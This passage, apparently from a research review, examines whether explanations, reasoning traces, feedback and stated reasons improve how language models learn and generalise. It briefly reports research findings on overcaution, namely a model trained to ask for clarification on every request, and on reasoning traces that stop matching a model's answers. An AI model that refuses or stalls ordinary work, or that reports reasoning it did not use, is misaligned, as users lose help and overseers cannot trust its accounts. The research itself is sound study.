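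C1's training explanations were justifications of this kind from the start. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them as if it were searching for the answer, which it already had. Stockfish had found that answer by examining far more positions than a few sentences could describe. Tang and colleagues call C1's explanations faithful but didn't measure whether they matched its choices. They found that reinforcement learning lowered C1's accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 26 to 22 percent, perhaps because the explanations for those puzzles had missed the real logic.

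QUEEN's training explanations are closer to a true account, because they describe the three-move comparison that determined the recommendation. But after training, QUEEN writes its explanation without carrying out that comparison as separate steps. In the example, it names the queen move before discussing any alternative.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's choice and adding reasons afterwards. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still be choosing its own move first and finding reasons later.

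## Do explanations improve what a model learns?

Most of the chess experiments didn't train the same model on the same moves with and without explanations, but researchers have made closer comparisons on other tasks. Their results depend partly on whether the model reads the explanation or has to produce it.

### Three places to put an explanation

A developer can give a model an explanation to read, train it to write the explanation before its answer, or train it to predict the explanation as a separate output. The table shows these options for an item from e-SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs with explanations written by people. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In this item, the first sentence describes a baby girl who tires of her toys and turns to a guitar, and the second is "A blonde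 baby."

| Role of the explanation | What the model reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | The two sentences | Neutral |
| Input | The two sentences and "Not all babies are blonde." | Neutral |
| Text before the answer | The two sentences | Not all babies are blonde. Neutral |
| Extra target | The two sentences | Neutral; as a separate output, "Not all babies are blonde." |

With the explanation e as input, the model learns P(y | x, e), the probability of the answer y given the sentences x and the explanation. When the model writes the explanation before answering, it learns P(e | x) and P(y | x, e), so a mistake in its explanation can carry over into its answer. When the explanation is an extra target, the model learns P(y | x) and P(e | x) together. The answer doesn't depend on the written explanation, but learning to predict the explanation can still improve the answer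 because the two outputs share most of their weights.

These choices also affect how people can use the model later. If a model needs explanations as input, someone has to supply them, and an explanation written by someone who knows the answer often gives it away. A developer can avoid this by having the model look up explanations of earlier questions. If explanations are instead an extra training target, the developer can stop asking the model for them after training.

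### Learning the harder rule

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) got good results with extra targets in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train software agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. One object might be the only green one, while every shape and texture appeared twice, so the agent had to compare all four. Some agents also had to predict short, program-written explanations of what an object was like or why a choice was right or wrong.

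Agents that predicted explanations solved the task more than 90 percent of the time. Without explanations, agents in a two-dimensional room mostly learned to spot odd colours and positions, and agents in a three-dimensional room did little better than chance.

In another experiment, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so a rule based on any one of these features fit every example. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so an agent's choice showed which rule it had learned. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to detect. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time. All the agents were trained with the same rewards, so the explanations determined which rule they learned. A statistics student who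 has only seen t tests in problems about rainfall faces the same ambiguity, and a teacher's explanation could resolve it.

Explanations of what the agent was doing helped much more than explanations of other objects in the room, and explanations picked at random from other rooms didn't help at all. Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help either, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. The agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar explanations.

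### When the model already knows

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) came to favour giving models explanations as input. They noted that earlier researchers had trained language models to produce explanations as well as answers, but that this had not made the answers more accurate.

They tested the input method on an invented task. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, reads 20 numbers and decides whether one particular number appears more often than another. A code at the start of the sequence determines which numbers to count, and the explanation says which numbers go with that code. With 500 main codes and ten examples of each, the model got about 62 percent right without explanations and more than 98 percent when it could look up explanations of earlier sequences. Ten times as many examples without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87 percent. But when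 there were just a few codes, the model could work out what to count from the examples, and explanations made no difference.

On three real datasets, looking up explanations did not significantly improve performance. With all the training data from e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.1 percent without explanations and 91.4 percent with them. Hase and Bansal concluded that, to help, an explanation must contain information the model can't easily infer, apply to other questions, and be easy to find when one of those questions comes up. The model must also be able to interpret it. Their two remaining conditions concern how well the model and its search for explanations work before training. "Not all babies are blonde" probably fails the first two conditions, since a language model can already infer this and few other questions depend on hair colour.

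A model can fail to use an explanation that seems clear to a person. When Hase and Bansal shortened their explanations to the two numbers that mattered, accuracy fell to about 75 percent. A person would have understood that those were the numbers to count, but the model treated them as two more numbers at the end of a list.

The two papers reach different conclusions about using explanations as inputs because their learners lacked different knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' agents could already see the objects, and learned which features to compare by predicting explanations. Hase and Bansal's model needed to know what a code meant, so having that information available during the test helped.

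### Explanations in the prompt

Current language models can read explanations in a prompt with no further training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six solved examples in front of each question, with or without explanations. The explanations came from people, from the model being tested, or from another model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models. In the first column, the models saw no examples but were asked to reason step by step before answering.

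| Task | No examples, reasoning first | Examples without explanations | With the model's own explanations | With human explanations | With explanations by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 91.6 |
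| Judging causes | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.4 |
| School mathematics | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.5 |

Human explanations made almost no difference on the two tasks that had them. The largest gains came from o3-mini's explanations on sarcasm and logic. But the prompts with explained examples also asked the model to explain its own answer, and the first column shows that reasoning before answering helps a lot on sarcasm and logic even without examples.

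Dhaini and colleagues then swapped the explanations between examples, in runs that used a different selection of examples. For sarcasm, accuracy with o3-mini's explanations fell from about 82 to 75 percent, no better than reasoning first with no examples. So most of the advantage over unexplained examples on this task didn't depend on each explanation matching its example. For logic, swapping GPT-4o-mini's explanations reduced accuracy from about 93 to 74 percent, so the content mattered much more there. Explanations taken from a different task lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average. All four models date from 2024, and newer models that already reason before answering may gain less from explained examples.

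Developers also write skill files, which are instructions that an AI agent reads before a certain kind of task, such as checking a company's invoices. Like other guidance in a prompt, a skill file doesn't change the model's weights. Hase and Bansal's conditions suggest that it will help most when it contains information the model couldn't infer, such as the company's own rules. The designer's notes in Liu's text games are a small-scale example of such information. The results with swapped explanations suggest that giving an agent the wrong file could do harm.

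### Explaining a broken proof

A model can become worse at a task when it also has to learn to explain it. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, trained models to repair proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They damaged about 39,000 correct proofs, for example by replacing a theorem with a similar one that didn't quite apply. This gave them 260,000 broken proofs, each with Lean's error message. DeepSeek-V3, a larger general model, wrote an explanation of each error and suggested a fix.

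One version of each model learned to write only the repaired proof, while the other learned to write the explanation and the suggested fix before it. Both versions had one attempt at each broken proof in the test.

| Model | Trained on repair only | Trained on explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2% | 27.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 36.9% | 31.9% |

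Before training, the Qwen model had repaired only 1.1 percent of the proofs, so both versions learned a lot. Writing explanations may have lowered accuracy because a wrong diagnosis led the model to a wrong repair, or because a small model had to learn two things at once. Wang and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities.

The explanations were more useful to another model. DeepSeek repaired 4 percent of the proofs when given the untrained Qwen model's explanations, and 29 percent when given the trained model's. It also did better with the trained model's explanations than with none. Some of this benefit may come from being told the answer, since many of the suggested fixes in the training data name the correct theorem. The Qwen model also repaired slightly more than 29 percent by itself when trained only on repair. For a developer who just wants repaired proofs, the explanations were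 a drawback, but they would be valuable to a person who has to understand the error.

### Training on written-out reasoning

Training a model on problems with written-out reasoning is like teaching students with worked examples. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called a trace. Researchers can damage the traces in a training set in ways no teacher would try on students, then see which kinds of damage affect what the model learns.

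Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 4,618 mathematics answers written by another model. Each answer was a long stretch of reasoning, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy step-by-step solution. The table shows the model's average score on four mathematics tests after training on answers damaged in different ways.

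| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning deleted, tidy solution kept | 49.5 |

(Li and colleagues also print 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

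The model learned from reasoning traces full of false arithmetic but gained little from traces whose correct steps had been shuffled. It had almost certainly learned arithmetic already in pretraining. It seems to have learned from the traces how to proceed, such as when to check a result or abandon an approach, and shuffling the steps destroys this information.

Probability may explain why replacing 70 percent of the digits did so little harm while replacing all of them was disastrous. If 70 percent of digits become random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 30 + 7 = 37 percent of the time, and each wrong digit only 7 percent. A model that learns to write the most likely digit will usually write the correct one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model learns to write random digits.

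Tidy solutions, like the finished polynomial proof, leave out the search that led to them, and the model trained only on tidy solutions did worse than the original model. Part of the drop in performance may have come from teaching it to skip reasoning it would otherwise have done.

### Reasoning borrowed from another problem

Li and colleagues' model had already learned a lot of mathematics. To find out what traces teach a model with no prior training, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. Some models learned from correct paths alone. Others also learned to write out the trace of a standard search program, which is a list of the squares the program considers while looking for a path. For a final group, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze.

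On new mazes of the type used in training, the models trained on paths alone solved 10 percent, those trained with the right traces solved 80 percent, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83 percent. On a second type of maze, the models trained with the right traces solved 56 percent and those trained with swapped traces solved 89 percent. The models trained with swapped traces never wrote a valid search, even when they found the right path.

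It isn't clear why an irrelevant search should help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping nearly all of them raised it again. They also found that reinforcement learning could improve answers while making the reasoning worse. After reinforcement learning, one model trained on correct traces solved 89 percent of mazes, up from 56 percent, but the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81 to 43 percent. The chess model trained on best moves changed in a similar way.

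*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports similar results for school mathematics. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82 percent of problems like those in training, without ever writing a valid trace. Shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each trace did little harm. The researchers caution that a model may do useful reasoning internally while writing an invalid trace. They also found that correct answers and valid traces appeared together less often on problems that needed more steps than those in training.

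A swapped trace still has its steps in a sensible order, unlike a shuffled one. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can benefit from the form of written reasoning without learning the reasoning itself. This differs from one account of why worked examples help people, in which students use correct steps to work out a rule. The finding also means that a model's correct answers are poor evidence that it has learned the method in its training examples.

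The content of training solutions still matters if the errors are bad enough. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a model write solutions based on invented formulas and false theorems, then trained a model with 2 billion weights on those solutions. The trained model got 8 percent of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 12 percent before training and 23 percent after training on sounder solutions. When only a quarter of the training solutions were bad, it got 18 percent right.

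### Do human examples hold a model back?

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek argued that a model trained to copy human reasoning may never explore better methods that people don't use. They trained a model called R1-Zero without examples of human reasoning, using reinforcement learning instead. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that this training rewarded correct solutions and ignored the content of the reasoning.

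Chandra and colleagues' main experiments seem to support this argument. The researchers trained models on different sources' solutions to the same competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by each of two of these models.

| Source of the training solutions | Model with 2 billion weights | Model with 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 30 |
| People, reworded by a larger model | 20 | 37 |
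| The larger model, with right answers | 23 | 34 |
| The larger model, with wrong answers | 19 | 32 |

Solutions written by people were the least useful, even though they were correct. They taught the smaller model no more than it could get from four examples in a prompt. Chandra and colleagues think this is because the wording was unfamiliar to the models, which predicted human solutions less accurately at the start of training. Many of the wrong-answer solutions also contained mostly sound reasoning. Six of the ten that were checked had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

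But the reworded solutions count against DeepSeek's argument. The larger model learned more from them than from anything else, even though they contained the same human reasoning. That model had been held back by the way people wrote their solutions rather than by the way they solved the problems.

The human solutions were also finished ones, like those in textbooks. If Li and colleagues are right that the false starts and checks matter most, these solutions left out the most useful part of human reasoning. A fairer test would use transcripts of experts thinking aloud, perhaps with gaps filled in by an interviewer, as researchers did with the surgeons.

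None of this shows whether human examples limit how good a model can eventually become. Chandra and colleagues used small models and didn't follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which could take a model beyond its examples. QUEEN became better at chess than the model that wrote its first explanations, which suggests that early examples need not set a limit, though it had a chess engine's help.

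### Models that explain their own behaviour

Developers can also train a model to explain its own answers. These explanations are easier to check than a person's account of their reasons, because researchers can change one thing in the question and ask again without the model remembering its first answer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study would have remembered their first choice if they had been asked to choose again with the stockings in a different order.

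In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: A", to see whether the hint changed its answers. They then trained the model to say, when given a question with the hint, how its answer would change if the hint were removed.

Training changes the model, so an explanation of its old behaviour can become false. Guo and colleagues penalised the model for changing its answers during training, which reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fit its new behaviour 79 percent of the time, even though its training examples had all described the old behaviour. In similar tests, the figure was 82 percent for judgements about people's conduct in personal stories and 63 percent for refusals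 of requests. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fit its old behaviour better.

The model therefore seems to have learned something more general than a set of old explanations. In another test, the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain only its answers to ordinary ones. It could then say, with about 90 percent accuracy, how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions. The researchers also copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question to another. Copies that changed its answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty.

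Guo and colleagues replaced the training examples with explanations of another model's behaviour, which were right for the model being trained only 53 percent of the time. The trained model's accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent, but it still described its own behaviour better than the other model's.

Each model in these experiments learned to explain the effect of only one kind of cue. Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to check. Dhaini and colleagues used two automatic measures of whether a model's explanation reflected its behaviour, and the measures disagreed about half the time. Even a correct answer about a hint shows only that the hint mattered, not why the model relied on it. A developer would need to know why to predict what the model will do with a different kind of hint.

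## Does feedback on the learner's own attempts beat explanations written in advance?

A master who talks while the apprentice works can wait for a mistake and respond to it, while someone writing an explanation for a textbook or a training set has to guess what the learner will get wrong. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with an invented algebra lesson modelled on real ones.

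The student, solving 7 − 2x = 5x, takes 2 from 7, keeps the x, and writes 5x = 5x. The tutor just says "Umm…", and the student sees that the line looks odd but doesn't know how to fix it. The tutor then asks for the value of 7 − 2x when x is 3. The student multiplies first, gets 1, and accepts that 7 − 2x can't be simplified to 5x. The next attempt has a wrong sign, which the student corrects after a reminder before solving the rest without help.

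This student already knew to multiply before subtracting, and did so as soon as x had a value, so explaining the rule in advance might have made no difference. The tutor could see from the mistake where the student had failed to apply the rule, and could stop helping once the mistakes stopped.

### When tutored students learn

VanLehn and his co-authors analysed sessions in which two experienced tutors helped college students with physics problems. For each principle a student had failed to use on a test before tutoring, they checked whether the student used it on the same test afterwards. When the student had got stuck, made a mistake or been unsure as the principle came up in tutoring, the student used it on the later test in 33 of 62 cases. When the tutor had applied the principle without letting the student try, the student used it later in only 3 of 14 cases.

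These figures suggest that it helps to let learners try first, but the researchers didn't decide at random when the tutors stepped in. They expected explanations to work better after a mistake and found no sign of this, though the numbers were small. Getting stuck may have made students think harder, whatever the tutor said next.

The tutors withdrew some of their help as the sessions went on. One principle was to tilt the axes of a diagram to simplify the equations. On the first problem that needed it, in 12 of 18 cases, the tutors suggested tilting the axes before the student could try. They did so in three cases on the second problem and one on the third. The study can't show whether withdrawing this help benefited the students, because the test happened to require a different version of the principle.

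*Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) summarises VanLehn's 2011 review of experiments on human and computer tutoring. The table shows how much better tutored students did than students who learned the same content without a tutor.

| Type of tutoring | What the student gets help with | Effect size | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, answers only | The final answer | 0.31 | 165 |
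| Program, each step | Each line of the solution | 0.76 | 28 |
| Program, reasoning | The reasoning behind each step | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human tutor | Anything | 0.79 | 10 |

VanLehn (2011) explains in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* that many people had expected tutoring to work better the more finely it divides the task. The review supports this only down to the level of single steps. A student whose final answer is wrong after ten steps has to search all ten for the error, while feedback on each step narrows the search to one. Discussing the reasoning within a step seems to add little. The lower figure for programs that do this probably reflects differences between the studies, since these programs did slightly better, by 0.16, in direct comparisons with programs that help with each step. Human tutors beat the step-by-step programs by 0.21 in ten direct comparisons, only three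 of which were statistically reliable.

Showing a learner the whole task and then asking them to repeat it can work badly. VanLehn et al. (2007) cite Wood and Middleton's study of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Three tutors relied almost entirely on this method, and Wood and Middleton called the results "disastrous". The children who learned most had tutors who gave them just enough help to continue.

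But an explanation written in advance can work well if the learner reads it after trying. Katz, Connelly and Allbritton had students type a one-paragraph answer to a physics question. Some then discussed their answer with an expert tutor, and others read a model answer. The tutored students learned no more than the readers. Timing may therefore be part of why tutoring works, and a textbook can partly imitate that timing by putting the explanation after the problem.

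### Tutors who stop explaining

In *Learning from human tutoring* (2001), Chi, Siler and colleagues tested how much a tutor's explanations contribute to learning. Eleven tutors each took an eighth-grade student through a text on the circulatory system, sentence by sentence, for almost two hours. On average, each tutor made 327 explanatory statements per session, and each student asked 14 questions.

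A week later, the same tutors taught different students. This time the researchers told the tutors to replace explanations and feedback with prompts such as "What's going on here?" Explanations fell from 327 to 7 per session and feedback comments from 94 to 44, while hints, leading questions and similar help rose from 31 to 100. The two groups' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the four sets of test questions. The students who had heard explanations scored 64, 45, 35 and 31 percent, and the prompted students scored 65, 46, 33 and 41 percent.

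The explanations did teach something. Nine of the tutors had given away answers to some of the test questions, and their students earned 75 percent of the available points on those questions. The prompted students earned only 44 percent on the same questions. Since they matched the other group overall, they must have done better on the remaining questions, probably because they had worked more out for themselves.

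Most of the explanations also had little to do with the student's difficulties. For about a third of the sentences, the tutor started explaining as soon as the sentence appeared, so the explanation was no better adapted to the student than a printed one. But the hints usually built on what the student had just said.

The experiment had only 11 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The tutors also had more experience with the text the second time. No group just read the text, but in an earlier experiment by Chi and others with a similar text, prompted students did 0.37 standard deviations better than students who read it twice.

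### A verdict or an explanation

Feedback doesn't always help. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 994 effect sizes from 435 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 after removing extreme values. Before those values were removed, 17 percent of the effects were negative.

Feedback helped more when it contained more information. The average effect was 0.24 for rewards and punishments, 0.46 for feedback that told students whether they were right or gave them the correct answer, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped them monitor their own work. The 0.99 figure comes from only 42 effects, and the studies differed in many other ways. Published articles also reported larger benefits than dissertations, so the averages may be too high.

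*The Power of Feedback Revisited* has one category for both telling students whether an answer was correct and giving them the correct answer. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, which pools 40 studies, separates the two. Telling students only whether an answer was correct had an effect size of 0.05, giving the correct answer 0.32, and giving an explanation or similar detail 0.49. In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets only the first kind of feedback, which had almost no effect on students.

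### Mistakes that an expert's solutions don't contain

A model fine-tuned only on an expert's solutions gets no practice at noticing that something is wrong, so it may well build on its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at one step in fifty. Its chance of completing a 30-step solution without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. In the other 45 percent of its attempts, it reaches a position like the algebra student's 5x = 5x, which never appears in correct solutions. Training texts with false starts and corrections give it some practice, but on another writer's mistakes.

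Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. But as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) explains, standard methods assign the same credit to every token in an attempt. If a proof fails at the last line, training discourages the correct lines as much as the wrong one. Researchers have tried several ways to give the model more information about its attempts.

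### Learning from a revised answer

One approach is to have the model revise its answer after reading written feedback, then train it to produce the revised answer straight away. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits an early version to Scheurer and colleagues in 2022. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined it with reinforcement learning:

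1. The model answers a question.
2. A critic writes feedback on the answer.
3. The model reads the feedback and writes a second answer.
4. Training makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original question, without the feedback.

The size of the change in step 4 depends on how the second answer's score compares with the average score of the model's first answers. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, an average score of 0.25. A correct revision then counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and a wrong one as −0.25. If the researchers had compared the revisions only with one another, eight correct revisions would all have counted as zero, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

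Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critic's feedback on its answers as an extra training target, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to predict explanations. Predicting feedback lets the model learn from failed attempts, which matters most when successes are rare. According to the researchers' analysis, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs on the order of a thousand tries to get a reliable signal from scores alone.

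The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, and the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion. The table shows how well the learner did after training, when it had one attempt at each question and no feedback. The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the row for stories shows a score out of 10.

| Task | Before training | Trained on scores alone | Trained on scores, with feedback to read | Trained on revised answers | Trained to predict feedback |
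|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who is lying | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Puzzles on a grid of zeros and ones | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Writing stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Written feedback helped a great deal with the puzzles and much less with mathematics. Some examples suggest that it helped by correcting habits that training on scores alone can leave in place. If a model answers that every problem is impossible, for instance, a critique can point out that the current one is solvable. The results for stories are harder to interpret because a language model graded them, and the learner may have picked up preferences that the critic and the grader share.

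The middle column shows that feedback during training isn't always enough to improve a model's first answers. This model read the critiques and earned points for both its first and second answers. It became better at revising, but its first answers were about as good as after training with scores alone, except on the grid puzzles.

In a further test on the liar puzzles and mathematics, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that marked the answer only as correct or incorrect. The method that trains on revised answers then worked less well, so information about the error helped more than a verdict alone, as it does with human students.

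But the experiments don't show that feedback beats solutions written in advance. The critic was about 30 times as large as the learner and could probably solve many of the problems, so its critiques may have revealed some of the solutions. The researchers didn't train another copy of the learner on the critic's own solutions to the same problems, so we can't tell whether the critiques added anything beyond those solutions.

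*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes another way to use critiques, in which the feedback comes before the answer. The model reads a question and the feedback that an answer received, and learns to write that answer. After training, a user can put favourable feedback in the prompt to get the kind of answer that receives such feedback.

### Correcting an attempt word by word

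A teacher model can also correct the student model's attempt at every token. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates its own probability for each token, given the text before it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student wrote the text, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. According to *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a copy of the student can do the job if it reads something the student hasn't seen, such as a correct solution, the result of running a program, or verbal feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example in which a model has to write a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n. Its answer uses the range from 1 to n + 1, which in the programming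 language Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." After reading this, the model recalculates the probability of each token it wrote, and the correction for that token is:

log [P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens)]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.08 (invented numbers), the correction is log(0.1), or about −2.3. If the probability stays the same, the correction is zero. In the researchers' example, most corrections were close to zero and the large ones were at the mistake, so the model located the mistake even though the feedback didn't specify which part of the program was wrong.

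Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on competitive programming with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model reached 48.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent when trained on scores alone, and it matched the score-only result after a quarter as many attempts. The advantage was greater for larger models, probably because they make better use of feedback.

Some of this advantage may not come from the written feedback. When another of the model's attempts at the same problem had succeeded, the model read that solution instead of the error message. In separate experiments on science questions and the use of software tools, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, the method still averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 66.6 for scores alone. Results also varied by subject. After five hours of training with this method, the Olmo 3 model scored 80.0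 percent in chemistry, compared with 57.5 for the better of two score-only versions, but in biology it scored 52.8, compared with 55.8.

Correcting one token at a time can also miss the best overall strategy, because each correction takes the earlier tokens as given. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this with a constructed two-step problem. Token-by-token correction settles on a strategy with an average reward of 1/3, while training that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5.

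### Hints that disappear

All these methods require the model to make some use of feedback, and training on scores alone also requires it to succeed occasionally. On a hard problem, the model may do neither. Song and colleagues mention methods that address this by showing the model the first part of an expert's solution during reinforcement learning and letting it complete the rest.

Suppose a solution has four steps and the model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the developer reveals the first three steps, it will succeed about once in ten. Once practice has raised its success on the last step to 90 percent, the developer can stop revealing the third step, and the model will still succeed about 9 percent of the time. The developer keeps removing steps until the model starts from the question alone.

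This resembles fading in worked examples, and it combines advance explanation with responsive teaching. An expert writes the solution beforehand, but the learner's results determine how much of it to show. The developer eventually has to remove all the hints. Otherwise the model may improve mainly at using hints, like the model that read feedback throughout training and improved mainly at using feedback.

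### Who writes the feedback

None of the large gains in these experiments came from human feedback. A language model wrote the critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments, and the programming feedback in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments came from running the code. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit* lists correct answers, test cases and compiler errors as typical sources of feedback.

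Human students may not lose much when a program, rather than a person, writes their feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no statistically significant difference between the two. The estimated difference was 0.25, with a plausible range of −0.11 to 0.60, so a moderate difference remains possible.

For models, the answer probably depends on what the feedback contains. One of Hübotter and colleagues' error messages reports a division by zero on line 73 and gives the input that caused it. A program can produce this reliably, and a human expert could add little about where the code failed. But the expert might also explain which case the programmer overlooked and how to look for such cases in future. An error message contains neither explanation, so we can't infer much from its success about whether people can convey this kind of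 knowledge through feedback.

Critiques by language models are closer to what a human teacher would write, and they show that a model can learn from prose about its mistakes. A human expert's critique might be more perceptive, or it might leave out as much as the surgeons' lessons did. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training may reinforce model critics' biases.

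Cost is the main obstacle to having people write the feedback. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, experts would have to write 80,000 critiques. At two minutes each, that would take about 2,700 hours, and the critiques become less relevant as the model stops making the mistakes they describe. Experts could instead critique a few hundred attempts, and a developer could check whether a model revises its answers better with their critiques than with ones written by a model. That would test the quality of human feedback without paying for a full training run.

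## Does teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour change how it generalises?

A critic can only comment on what a model has already done, but developers also want models to behave well in situations that nobody thought to include in training. For this they rely heavily on examples of good conduct, which usually fit several different values. A model that declines to forge a document could have learned to be honest, to avoid getting caught, or to leave documents alone. The difference shows only in a new situation, so more examples of the same kind won't settle which value it learned, just as more filled objects couldn't separate two rules in the object game.

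Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a small case of this in training Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did so. Each conversation looked sensible, but every one also fit the rule "always ask". After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

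### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether a model generalises differently from the same examples if it first reads the reasons for the behaviour they show. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations. A language model writes many documents that discuss a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave, and the model being trained learns to predict these documents as it would any other text.

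In their simplest experiment, the example conversations expressed only tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The researchers wrote two Specs, one explaining these tastes by the value of affordable, accessible things and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small pretrained model, each on documents about a different Spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

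The copy that had read about affordability went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were consistent with several lessons, and the text each copy had read determined which one it learned. Explanations played the same role for Lampinen and colleagues' agents, determining which feature they based their choices on.

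The documents might have had this effect even without the fine-tuning on cheese. A model trained on thousands of pages in favour of America may become more pro-American whatever fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues tested this with models that were trained on the documents but then had only general fine-tuning. These models showed the intended values less strongly than those fine-tuned on cheese.

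Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models with a stricter measure. In an invented example, a model gives pro-American answers 30 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 35 percent after the cheese conversations alone, 50 percent after the documents alone, and 70 percent after both. The separate gains of 5 and 20 points would bring it to 55 percent, so the other 15 points come from the combination. Only those 15 points are evidence that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations.

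Testing the two values in six models gave twelve such comparisons. The combination had a clear positive effect in six, a marginal effect in one, and no detectable effect in five. The Llama model gained 16 points on American values and nothing on affordability, while a Mistral model gained 20 points on affordability and almost nothing on American values. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring. The effect seems real, but a developer couldn't rely on getting it.

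### From cheese to harmful acts

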